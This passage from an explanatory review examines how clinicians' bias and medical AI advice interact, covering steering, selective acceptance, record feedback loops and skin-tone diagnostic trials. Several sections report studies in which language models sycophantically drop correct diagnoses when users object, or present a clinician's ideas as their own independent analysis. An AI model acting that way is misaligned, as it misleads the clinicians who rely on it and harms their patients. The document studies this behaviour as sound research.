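On average, the models in Lopez's study gained far more from good clinician input than they lost from bad input. But the gains came when the clinician had already listed the correct diagnosis, so much of the improvement may be copying, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. Steering made the models worse when the clinician was wrong, which is when a patient benefits most from a second opinion.

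Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same heart disease, and clinicians think of it for 90 of the men and 70 of the women. A model working alone lists it for 70 percent of each group. If the clinicians' opinions change the model's answers by Lopez's averages, it lists the disease in 90.4 percent of cases where the clinician thought of it and 64.6 percent of cases where the clinician did not. The model then lists it for 87.8 percent of the men and 82.7 percent of the women. The clinicians' opinions produce this gap of about 5 points, even though the model reacts to them in the same way for both sexes.

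The number of patients whom both the clinician and the model miss matters more. Without steering, the model would list the disease for 7 of the 10 men and 21 of the 30 women whom the clinicians missed. Both would then miss 3 men and 9 women, a gap of 6 points. The gap grows to about 7 points with average steering and to about 12 with GPT-4o's loss of 29.8 points.

Even this last figure is smaller than the clinicians' original gap of 20 points. As in the earlier arithmetic, steering reduces the benefit of an unbiased model but does not by itself make the clinician and model together more biased than the clinician alone. They could become more biased if the model also followed the clinician's doubts more readily for one group, or if it persuaded clinicians to drop correct diagnoses.

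### Steering and sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes, whether or not it is true. Lopez and colleagues distinguish it from steering, in which the model includes the clinician's ideas in what it presents as its own analysis. Steering is much harder for a doctor to notice, because the doctor can see a model change its answer after an objection but can't easily see that its "independent" list would have been different if the doctor had typed nothing.

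Training on human preferences is one likely cause of sycophancy. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) give this explanation in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, though their experiment did not vary the training. They questioned ten models about 897 diagnostic cases and objected up to four times, starting with mild confusion and ending with open skepticism. Gemini models kept their original diagnosis in more than 80 percent of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5 percent.

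On a second set of questions, with clear yes, no or maybe answers, most of the models were more likely to change correct answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 changed 88 percent of its correct answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. A doctor who objects to everything would therefore make such a model less accurate.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found much lower rates with a stricter test. They asked five open models 500 medical questions and made one false claim about each question. The models adopted the claim in 2.5 percent of trials when it came with the question, and in 7.0 percent when it came as an objection to a correct answer. By contrast, Kim and Luo's group used four rounds of objections and counted any change of answer, even to one the user had not suggested.

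After a correct answer, the models gave in to 9.0 percent of objections from users who said they were physicians, compared with 5.1 percent for laypeople. After adjustment for the question and the model, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for physicians. Deferring to doctors is often sensible because they usually know more, but it gives a biased doctor more influence over a model than a biased patient has.

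The models gave in 16.6 percent of the time on questions about how common diseases are and who is at risk, compared with 1.8 to 5.5 percent for other subjects. False beliefs about race and sex often concern these questions, such as the belief that women of a certain age rarely have heart attacks. Ping and colleagues did not test such beliefs separately, so it is still a guess that models would be especially likely to accept them.

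To look for a mechanism, the researchers classified the sentences in two models' written reasoning. A model gave in about 77 percent of the time when more than 40 percent of its sentences after an objection reconsidered its own answer, and less than 2 percent of the time when few did. The models also examined invented evidence more closely when the user offered it after an answer rather than with the question. These are correlations, and a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision.

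Lopez and colleagues also tested how models respond to arguments against their diagnoses. They argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the correct one, and for the correct diagnosis if it had chosen a wrong one.

| Model | Change in listing the correct diagnosis after misleading input | Gave up a correct diagnosis | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
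| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | −11.7 points | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 points | 45.7% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | −3.9 points | 6.6% | 11.9% |

The models that resisted wrong arguments also tended to resist right ones. Qwen3 with reasoning would rarely adopt a doctor's prejudice, but it would also rarely accept a doctor's correction of its own bias.

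A model that resists steering may still give in when a clinician disagrees with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning lost only 3.2 points after a misleading list, but it gave up a correct diagnosis in 43 percent of cases when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and in 74 percent when the clinician merely asserted it. A hospital that wants to know how a model reacts to biased doctors would have to test it with both misleading lists and direct disagreement.

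How a false finding is presented can affect whether a model accepts it. In a small pilot with 20 medical imaging cases, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave models the same false finding either as the output of a software tool or as prose attributed to a person. The strongest model accepted it in 8 percent of eligible cases when it came as tool output and in 77 percent when it came as prose, which is how clinicians' opinions usually reach a model. The two versions differed in both source and format, so the pilot can't show which caused the difference.

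Older models were also easy to mislead about images. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that imitated specific faults in doctors' thinking. When an overconfident physician suggested a wrong diagnosis, GPT-4.1 chose it 50 percent of the time. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the researchers kept only prompts that had misled models in preliminary trials.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of patients' beliefs about their own illness, points out that a changed answer is not always sycophancy, because the user may have supplied new information. But the models it tested changed their leading diagnosis more often when a patient simply disagreed than when most patients named another disease. Simple disagreement contains little medical information, so the models seem to have responded partly to the disagreement itself. Larger models and models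 with medical training still changed their answers, but less often.

### How to test whether prejudice passes to the model

None of these experiments measured the whole path from a clinician's prejudice to a model's advice. Lopez's misleading lists had nothing to do with the patient's race or sex. Huang and colleagues varied both the wording and the patient's identity, but they compared the size of the two effects and did not report whether the same stigmatizing sentence did more harm to some groups than others. They published the models' raw answers, so other researchers could check this.

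A complete test needs two measurements for each group of patients. One is *f*, the share of patients about whom clinicians make a doubtful remark. The other is *D*, the number of percentage points by which that remark lowers the model's rate of recommending treatment. For groups A and B,

model's gap with the clinician's input = model's gap alone + *f*_B × *D*_B − *f*_A × *D*_A.

Suppose the model treats both groups equally when clinicians make no such remark, and clinicians make one about 10 percent of patients in group A and 30 percent of equally sick patients in group B. If the remark lowers the treatment rate by 20 points for the group A patients who receive it and 30 points for those in group B, the overall rate falls by 2 points in group A and 9 in group B, a gap of 7 points. Had the drop been 20 points in both groups, the gap would have been 4. The other 3 points come from the model's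 stronger reaction to doubts about group B.

A good test could start with Centola's films of a white man and a Black woman with the same chest pain. Each clinician would watch one film, write a note and type a first diagnosis. Researchers would give the model only a list of the medical facts, then the clinician's note, then the note with the diagnosis. The difference between the two patients' results at each step would show how much bias came from the model itself, the note's wording and the stated diagnosis. Running every version many times would separate these effects from random changes in the model's answers.

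The researchers could then run a counterfactual test on each note. If the model's response to the same doubtful sentence changed, the model would be adding its own bias to the clinician's. Finally, they could show some clinicians advice based on their own notes and others advice based only on the facts, and compare the two groups' decisions.

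## Whether clinicians accept mainly the advice that agrees with them

A model that keeps its own answer when a clinician is wrong helps the patient only if the clinician then changes their mind. *Selective acceptance*, following advice more often when it agrees with what one already thinks, could prevent that. Rodman suspects that clinicians do this, and in the earlier invented example it widened a 10-point gap to 23 points even though the model was unbiased. Clinicians with automation bias would instead follow most advice, whatever they thought beforehand.

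Advice can agree with a clinician by being close to the clinician's own answer about the patient, or by fitting a belief about the patient's group. Suppose a man and a woman each have a 30 percent risk of a heart attack. The model estimates both risks correctly, while a clinician estimates 28 percent for the man and 10 percent for the woman. If the clinician gives the model's figure a weight of 0.6 when it is close to their own and 0.4 when it is far away, their estimates become 29.2 and 18 percent, and the gap shrinks from 18 points to 11.2. With a weight of 0.6 for both patients, it would have shrunk to 7.2. Preferring advice close to their own answer therefore loses some of the benefit of an unbiased model, but here it doesn't make the clinician more biased. A clinician who prefers advice that fits a belief about groups, accepting bad news about one group and good news about another, can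 become more biased.

### What the data would look like

To detect selective acceptance, researchers have to look at cases in which the clinician and the model disagree, rather than at the overall acceptance rate, and separate those cases by the patient's group and by what the model recommends. The table shows the share of the model's advice that three invented clinicians accept in such cases.

| Invented clinician | Group A, "treat" | Group A, "do not treat" | Group B, "treat" | Group B, "do not treat" |
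|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong automation bias | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows half of all advice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Selective by group | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

If all four situations are equally common, the last two clinicians both accept 50 percent of advice overall, but only one of them treats the groups differently.

Researchers also need to know what clinicians would have decided without the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which physicians saw the AI's suggestions with others in which the AI ran hidden in the background. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) if they saw it and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) if they did not. Much of the agreement with displayed errors may therefore have been mistakes physicians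 would have made anyway, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

### Pathologists and a wrong second opinion

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether experts prefer advice close to their own answer. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Errors in these estimates matter because some genetic tests are unreliable on samples with too few tumor cells. Two weeks later, the participants assessed the same images again with an estimate from a real AI model on the screen.

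The further a participant's first estimate was from the AI's, the further the final estimate was too. Rosbach and colleagues recognize that this pattern alone doesn't show selective acceptance. Someone who always moves 40 percent of the way toward the AI's estimate will end up 6 points away after starting 10 points away, and 18 points away after starting 30 points away.

They therefore estimated how much weight participants gave to each source, using only cases in which the first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five percentage points. When the AI's figure was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate, and wrong in the same direction, participants gave it a weight of 0.60 and their own estimate a weight of 0.25. When the AI's figure was more than 15 points away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Participants were also more confident when the AI's figure was close,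 averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

The way the researchers selected cases may exaggerate this difference. Suppose an image contains 40 percent tumor cells, a pathologist first estimates 70, and the AI estimates 40. If the pathologist adopts the AI's figure, the final answer is right and the case is dropped from the analysis, but if the pathologist keeps 70, the case stays in. The analysis therefore leaves out some of the cases in which people followed distant advice. It doesn't leave out cases in which they followed nearby advice, because the AI was wrong there too and following it still gave a wrong answer. The experiment suggests that experts favor advice close to their own estimates, but it doesn't establish how strongly.

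Half the images came with a ten-second timer. Participants' average reliance on the AI was 0.55 with the timer and 0.49 without it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure weakened the preference for agreeable advice. But they based this conclusion only on the distance pattern, which would also weaken if hurried people gave more weight to all advice.

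They also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong decision when the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study. This is not necessarily irrational, since agreement gives physicians little reason to reconsider, but it is dangerous when the model and the physician have learned the same prejudice.

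### Clinicians often do change their minds

Other medical studies found that clinicians often accept advice that contradicts them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made diagnoses from ear images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. The diagnoses differed in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 79 percent of those. Senior residents switched in 84 percent and professors of ear medicine in 66 percent.

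Clinicians were usually right to switch to the AI's answer. The final diagnosis was correct in 96 percent of cases when they accepted its answer and in 32 percent when they rejected it. Even the professors were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections. Because this model was accurate, the professors' greater independence often left them with the wrong diagnosis, though it might protect patients from a biased model.

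The opposite problem appears in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 percent of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. A correct suggestion led them to fix a wrong first diagnosis in only 8 percent of cases.

*Do as AI say* found that physicians generally tended to agree with advice. They often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a colleague, and those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree. This resembles automation bias more than selective acceptance, although it applied equally to human advice. However, the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reported that people agreed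 with wrong recommendations less often than with right ones, and that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong ones.

These results don't support the claim that clinicians ignore all advice that contradicts them. But none of the studies compared how often clinicians accepted advice for patients of different races or sexes. A clinician could accept 79 percent of contrary advice overall and still accept much less when the advice favors a patient from a particular group.

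### Answering before or after the model

The trial by Everett and colleagues also measured whether doctors revise answers they have already given. Of its 70 doctors, 43 answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis and could then revise their answers. The other 27 saw the analysis first.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the model's analysis | 75% |
| The same doctors after seeing it | 82% |
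| Doctors who saw the analysis first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the analysis still improved after seeing it. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The three-point difference in overall score between these doctors and those who saw the analysis first could be due to chance. On the diagnosis and next steps alone, however, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

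Doctors who answered first may have changed their answers less because they were reluctant to abandon a choice they had already made. They also showed the model their answers, which may have steered it toward agreeing with them and given them less reason to change. When doctors went first, the model listed more of their diagnoses and recommended all of their next steps in 52 percent of sampled cases, compared with 24 percent when the model went first. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record the doctors' answers but hide them from the model.

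In each group, at least 96 percent of doctors agreed that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. For doctors who answered first, some of that confidence came from the model repeating their own ideas. This supports Rodman's worry about confidence more than his worry about ignored corrections. The trial did not compare patients by race or sex, so it can't show whether either group became more or less biased.

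### Judges and officials outside medicine

The clearest evidence that people accept advice selectively by group comes from the public-sector research mentioned earlier, not from medicine. Participants assessed teachers using predictions of their performance. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, and the experiments showed no automation bias. Selective acceptance can therefore occur among people who don't defer to machines in general.

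American courts provide evidence from real decisions. Kentucky gave its judges scores for each defendant's risk of rearrest or missing a court date, and in 2011 it also began recommending against money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. According to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. But *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges ignored the recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which increased the racial gap in release before trial. Researcher Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

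*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites several studies in which judges' uneven use of risk scores widened racial gaps in detention. However, *Man and machine* (2026) describes a systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence that effects differed by race or ethnicity, though the reviewers complained of a lack of good studies.

Rejecting a tool's advice selectively can correct its bias. Judges in Virginia departed from recommendations that would have lengthened young people's sentences, which limited some of the tool's potential harm. But they also gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score.

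These court studies compare defendants who have the same score but may differ in other ways. A judge who departs from a recommendation may have seen something relevant that the score left out, so prejudice may not explain all of the difference. Doctors also see things a model doesn't, so a hospital that audited their overrides would face the same difficulty.

Albright suggests that one reason people follow recommendations is that the recommendation takes part of the blame if, for example, a judge releases someone who then commits a crime. A doctor already inclined to send a patient home might feel similarly protected from blame if a model agreed, and feel less need for that protection if it recommended further tests. The doctor would then accept advice selectively without believing that the model is right, but Albright's evidence concerns judges.

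### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Clinicians use a tool repeatedly, so they might notice its bias from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 105 physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

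In both groups, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, so the labels were uninformative. Yet physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of the others. Afterward, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

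The physicians made the labels look right by giving the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive". At these treatment rates, about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients got the drug, and about 19 would recover. In the other group, about 17 got it and about 14 would recover. A physician who remembered only how many patients in each group got better would think the AI had been right. To discover the error, the physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

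In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78 percent of patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both. They would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and 8 in the second, because they had treated about twice as many in the first.

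The process begins as automation bias, since the physicians had no opinion about these patients before they saw the labels. The labels then create an expectation, and physicians gather evidence mostly where they expect success, which makes the process hard to distinguish from selective acceptance. In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes toward AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

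If such labels followed race or sex, physicians with no prejudice could treat one group 34 percentage points less often, and their own experience could then seem to justify it. But Vinas and colleagues gave physicians almost no other information. Real doctors know the patient's history and can ask a colleague, and a real drug comes with published trials. Participants may also have assumed that someone had validated the AI. On the other hand, they learned each result immediately, whereas many doctors never find out what happened to a patient they sent home.

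### After the AI is gone

A model's bias can persist in its users' decisions after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) showed this with students and online volunteers, not clinicians. Participants looked at images made of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. Half the participants learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease. An AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong on those with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light.

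In the second of three experiments, 199 people classified 60 images, half of them with the AI's help. Everyone then classified 25 more without it. On the images that the AI always got wrong, the error rates were:

| Group | First phase | Second phase, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI's help in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| Worked alone throughout | 6% | 5% |

About half of the AI's effect remained after the advice stopped. The second phase also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These had no right answer, and the AI had never given advice on them. Former AI users classified 2.9 of the five in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for the other participants. The former users seem to have learned something like a rule from the AI and applied it to new cases.

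In the third experiment, one group worked alone first and used the AI afterward. Despite this practice, their error rate on the critical images rose from 7 to 37 percent once the AI's advice appeared. The group that used the AI first had an error rate of 37 percent with it and still 33 percent after losing it. In this experiment, 81 percent of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. Participants may have learned the wrong rule, or they may have stopped looking carefully and been slow to start again. In medicine, carelessness should fade within a shift, but a learned rule could last for years. The experiments were too short to show which explanation is right. They also used colored cells, which nobody has prior beliefs about. Doctors might resist a model's bias because of their medical knowledge, or absorb it more easily because of an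 existing prejudice.

The result also affects how to run trials. If the same clinicians work with a biased model first and without it afterward, some of its bias will carry over into the second phase. The trial would then underestimate the model's effect.

### Feedback through medical records

A model trained on past decisions copies the errors in them, so a bias that one model passes to clinicians could reach the next model through patients' records. The physicians in the sensitivity experiments would have left such misleading records. A new model that learned only each group's recovery rate would get about 65 and 48 percent, which seem to confirm the false labels.

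AI-drafted notes could create the same loop if a model drafts a note with a phrase that casts doubt on the patient, a busy clinician approves it, and a later model is trained on it. The first steps are realistic, since the AI drafts that Zhou's group examined already contained words from a list of stigmatizing terms. The idea that this has made any later model more biased is conjecture.

The averaging formula gives an idea of how such a loop might behave. Suppose each new model copies the gap in the decisions that clinicians made with the previous one. If the clinicians' own gap *H* and the weight *w* stay the same, and the first model's gap is *M*, then after *n* rounds

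pair's gap = *H* + *w*ⁿ(*M* − *H*).

With *H* at 10 points, *w* at 0.4 and an unbiased first model, the pair's gap is 6 points in the first round, 8.4 in the second and 9.4 in the third. The loop gradually removes the advantage of an unbiased model, because each new version learns more of its users' bias, but it doesn't make bias grow without limit. A first model with a 20-point gap would produce gaps of 14, 11.6 and 10.6 points, so the loop would also gradually reduce the harm from a very biased model.

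If selective acceptance adds *s* points in every round, the gap approaches *H* + *s*/(1 − *w*) instead of *H*. With *s* at 3 points and an unbiased first model, the gap is 9, then 12.6, then 14 points, rising toward 15. If clinicians also absorb part of the pair's gap into their own habits, as the volunteers absorbed the AI's error, *H* rises too and the formula no longer sets a limit. Training on physicians' new judgments would stop this feedback only if those physicians hadn't seen the model's advice.

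## Gaps between patients measured with and without AI

The gap between groups of patients tends to widen with selective acceptance and narrow with good advice. Three research groups measured the net effect by recording people's decisions with and without AI. The gap stayed about the same in one study, grew in another and may have shrunk in the third.

### One chest-pain case and GPT-4

Goh and colleagues used the chest-pain films from Centola's experiment. They showed each of 50 American physicians the film of either the white man or the Black woman, without revealing that the study was partly about the patient's race and sex. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after getting GPT-4's help. For the first two questions, everyone read the same response, which the researchers had generated in advance. For the two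 treatment questions, physicians could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked.

| Patient in the film | Correct before GPT-4's help | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |
| Difference, from unrounded scores | 16 points | 15 points |

Goh and colleagues concluded from the equal gains that GPT-4 neither introduced nor worsened bias, but their trial was a weak test of that conclusion.

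The physicians were more accurate with the Black woman than with the white man from the start, whereas the clinicians in Centola's study had treated her worse. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have taken more care because a researcher was watching them by video, or that clinicians' bias is not consistent. Either way, the physicians showed no overall bias against her for GPT-4 to reduce or worsen.

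GPT-4 also had little opportunity to introduce a bias, because the prepared response was identical for both patients. The researchers had tried prompts with and without demographic details, and the suggested answers stayed similar throughout the study period. But by May 2024, the same prompts sometimes led ChatGPT to recommend a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department, the wrong answer that 62 percent of the physicians had chosen at first. In ordinary use, physicians could therefore get different advice about identical patients, which the prepared response prevented.

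The two treatment questions were closer to ordinary use. One physician told GPT-4 that they believed a drug was unsafe in this situation and asked whether that was correct. This kind of prompt can influence a model's answer. Another physician described a 65-year-old's history and test results without mentioning race or sex. If most physicians left out race and sex, GPT-4 could not have responded to them.

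### How large a change the trial could have missed

Good advice normally helps more where there are more mistakes to correct. The physicians were initially wrong on 53 percent of questions about the white man and 37 percent of those about the Black woman. If all the advice was right and no physician abandoned a correct answer, they corrected 34 percent of their mistakes about him (18/53) and 46 percent of their mistakes about her (17/37). Correcting 39 percent for both would have raised their accuracy to about 68 percent for him and 77 percent for her, shrinking the gap from 16 points to about 10.

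The trial was too small to tell whether this happened. The measured change in the gap was only 0.02 of a question, with a *p*-value of 0.88. This implies a standard error of about 0.13 questions, or 3.3 percentage points, which is a measure of how much the result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial.

The published figures are rounded, but a separate estimate gives nearly the same answer. Physicians gained about 0.7 questions on average. If 70 percent of them gained one question and the rest gained none, the standard deviation of the gains would be √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.46. The standard error of the difference between two groups of 25 would then be

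0.46 × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.13 questions.

It would be larger if some physicians gained two questions or lost one.

With a standard error of 3.3 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the gap runs from about 7 points narrower to 6 points wider. The trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if the true change was about 9 points or more. It could easily have missed the 6-point narrowing that equal acceptance would produce, or a widening of the same size. Detecting a 6-point change with the same 80 percent chance would take about 120 physicians, and a 2-point change would take more than 1,000.

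Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in the total score, because sending the patient to the emergency department counts as much as choosing the right medicine. As in Centola's experiment, there was only one film of each patient.

Goh's result shows "no detected difference, not proof of none", which is how Young and Matthews describe the similarly uncertain opioid results in their pain audit.

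### An even-handed image model that widened a gap

AI can widen a gap between two groups of patients even when its advice is equally accurate for both. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) found this in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Participants gave up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. They then saw the AI's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or make it their leading diagnosis.

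The AI was an image model, not a language model. The researchers had trained it on 31,219 photographs of skin conditions. Its only input was the picture, so nothing a physician typed could affect its output.

Without AI, physicians' leading diagnoses were right less often for dark skin than for light skin, by 5 percentage points among dermatologists and 3 among primary care physicians. Lack of experience probably explains part of the gap, because skin diseases can look different on dark skin. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black or purple on dark skin. Two-thirds of the primary care physicians said they had not had enough training in diagnosing patients of color. Primary care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients had a larger gap, of 7 points, in how often any of their three diagnoses was right.

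The photographs of light and dark skin showed different people, so some of the starting gap could also come from one set being harder to diagnose. This matters less for measuring the AI's effect, because each physician diagnosed the same photograph before and after seeing the AI's suggestion.

For the eight main diseases in Groh and colleagues' study, the model was right on 58 percent of photographs of dark skin and 56 percent of those of light skin. With its help, dermatologists got the leading diagnosis right 36 percent of the time, up from 27 percent, and primary care physicians 22 percent, up from 13 percent. But among primary care physicians, the accuracy gap between skin tones widened by 5 percentage points (*p* = 0.008).

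About a third of the photographs showed dark skin. Combined with the published averages, that implies roughly these figures for primary care physicians:

| Correct leading diagnoses, estimated | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 14% | 11% | 3 points |
| Physicians with the model | 25% | 17% | 8 points |

Physicians diagnosed disease more accurately with the model, but their accuracy improved only about half as much for dark skin as for light skin. Under the averaging formula, the gap should have been between the physicians' 3 points in favor of light skin and the model's 2 points in favor of dark skin. Instead it grew to about 8 points in favor of light skin, wider than the gap for the physicians or the model alone.

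In the earlier equation for accuracy with advice, the gain from good corrections is (1 − *p*)*qh*, where *p* and *q* are the accuracies of the physician and the model, and *h* is the share of right corrections the physician accepts. Physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, so the calculation can ignore those losses. If the physicians' and the model's mistakes were unrelated, then

light skin: *h* = 0.106 / (0.86 × 0.56) = 22%

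dark skin: *h* = 0.056 / (0.89 × 0.58) = 11%.

Primary care physicians seem to have adopted a correct suggestion as their leading diagnosis about half as often for patients with dark skin as for patients with light skin. If they had done so equally often for both groups, the gap would have stayed close to 3 points or shrunk slightly.

This uneven acceptance need not come from prejudice. A physician who has never seen a Lyme rash on dark skin may be unable to recognize that the model is right. Groh and colleagues similarly propose that the suggestions made physicians consider diseases they could not rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

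The gap between patients did not widen significantly when dermatologists used the AI, which suggests that expertise helps, though the evidence is stronger for the full list of possible diagnoses than for the leading one. The AI's effect on the gap differed between dermatologists and primary care physicians by 8 points for the full list (*p* = 0.034) and by 4 points for the leading diagnosis (*p* = 0.227). The 4-point difference could be due to chance.

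### A balanced model for lay users and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The AI systems in this study also diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and the researchers trained them to perform similarly on light and dark skin.

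In the first experiment, 623 people without medical backgrounds each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. With its help, participants' accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent, and the accuracy gap between light and dark skin fell from 3.2 to 1.7 percentage points, which Xu and colleagues describe as a relative reduction of 46.9 percent.

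The evidence that the gap fell from 3.2 to 1.7 with AI is weak. The gap was statistically significant without AI (*p* = 0.007) and not significant with it (*p* = 0.166), but the change in the gap was not significant (*p* = 0.356). One table in the preprint also lists the change as 0.6 points in the other direction, which is inconsistent with that fall.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph without a list of options. Xu and colleagues focused on four diseases for which earlier research had found large gaps between skin tones. Without AI, 11.5 percent of the physicians' leading diagnoses were right. AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and the gap between skin tones fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points.

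This change was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.641). Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 8.7 points narrower to 5.3 points wider, so AI could have eliminated the physicians' gap or doubled it. The study provides good evidence that AI made physicians more accurate, but not that it narrowed the gap between patients.

### Why it matters that the model was balanced

The results for lay users show how a less balanced model could have affected the gap. Some participants also received explanations of the AI's diagnosis from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. It did not make the diagnosis itself. These participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, the average change is therefore

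13.4*q* − 21.1(1 − *q*) = 34.5*q* − 21.1.

With *q* at 0.833, as in the experiment, the gain is 7.6 points. If the AI were right less than 61 percent of the time, these users would be less accurate with it than without it.

The same equation applies to the gap between patients. If the AI's effect is the same for both skin tones, a ten-point gap in its accuracy adds about 3.5 points to the gap in users' accuracy. Xu and colleagues report a 9.1-point gap between skin tones for a mole classifier with ordinary training and a 2.1-point gap for the balanced version. Using the ordinary version instead would have added about 2.4 points to the gap between patients, more than the whole reported reduction.

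Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the senior researchers, also thinks lay users benefited mainly because the AI was good. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes her as saying that lay users did better because they relied more on the models, and that a wrong prediction hurt them more than a right one helped.

Wrong predictions had little effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and medical students doing the same task did defer to the AI more. But the physicians were right only 11.5 percent of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. For physicians with such low accuracy, a model that performed worse on dark skin would do harm mainly by giving fewer correct suggestions, rather than by leading them to abandon correct diagnoses.

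### Why the two skin studies differ

The two results for primary care physicians may not conflict. The gap widened by 5 points in Groh's experiment and narrowed by 1.7 points in Xu's. The difference between these changes has a *p*-value of about 0.10, calculated from the published *p*-value and confidence interval, so it could be due to chance.

If the difference is real, the accuracy of the advice could explain it. Xu and colleagues point out that their AI was right in about 79 percent of the cases physicians saw, compared with 47 percent for Groh's model. Groh's group also made a second version by replacing 65 percent of the model's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84 percent. According to Xu and colleagues, that version reduced the gap among primary care physicians, as their own AI did. Comparing Groh's two versions gives better evidence than comparing the two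 studies, because Groh's group assigned physicians to the versions at random.

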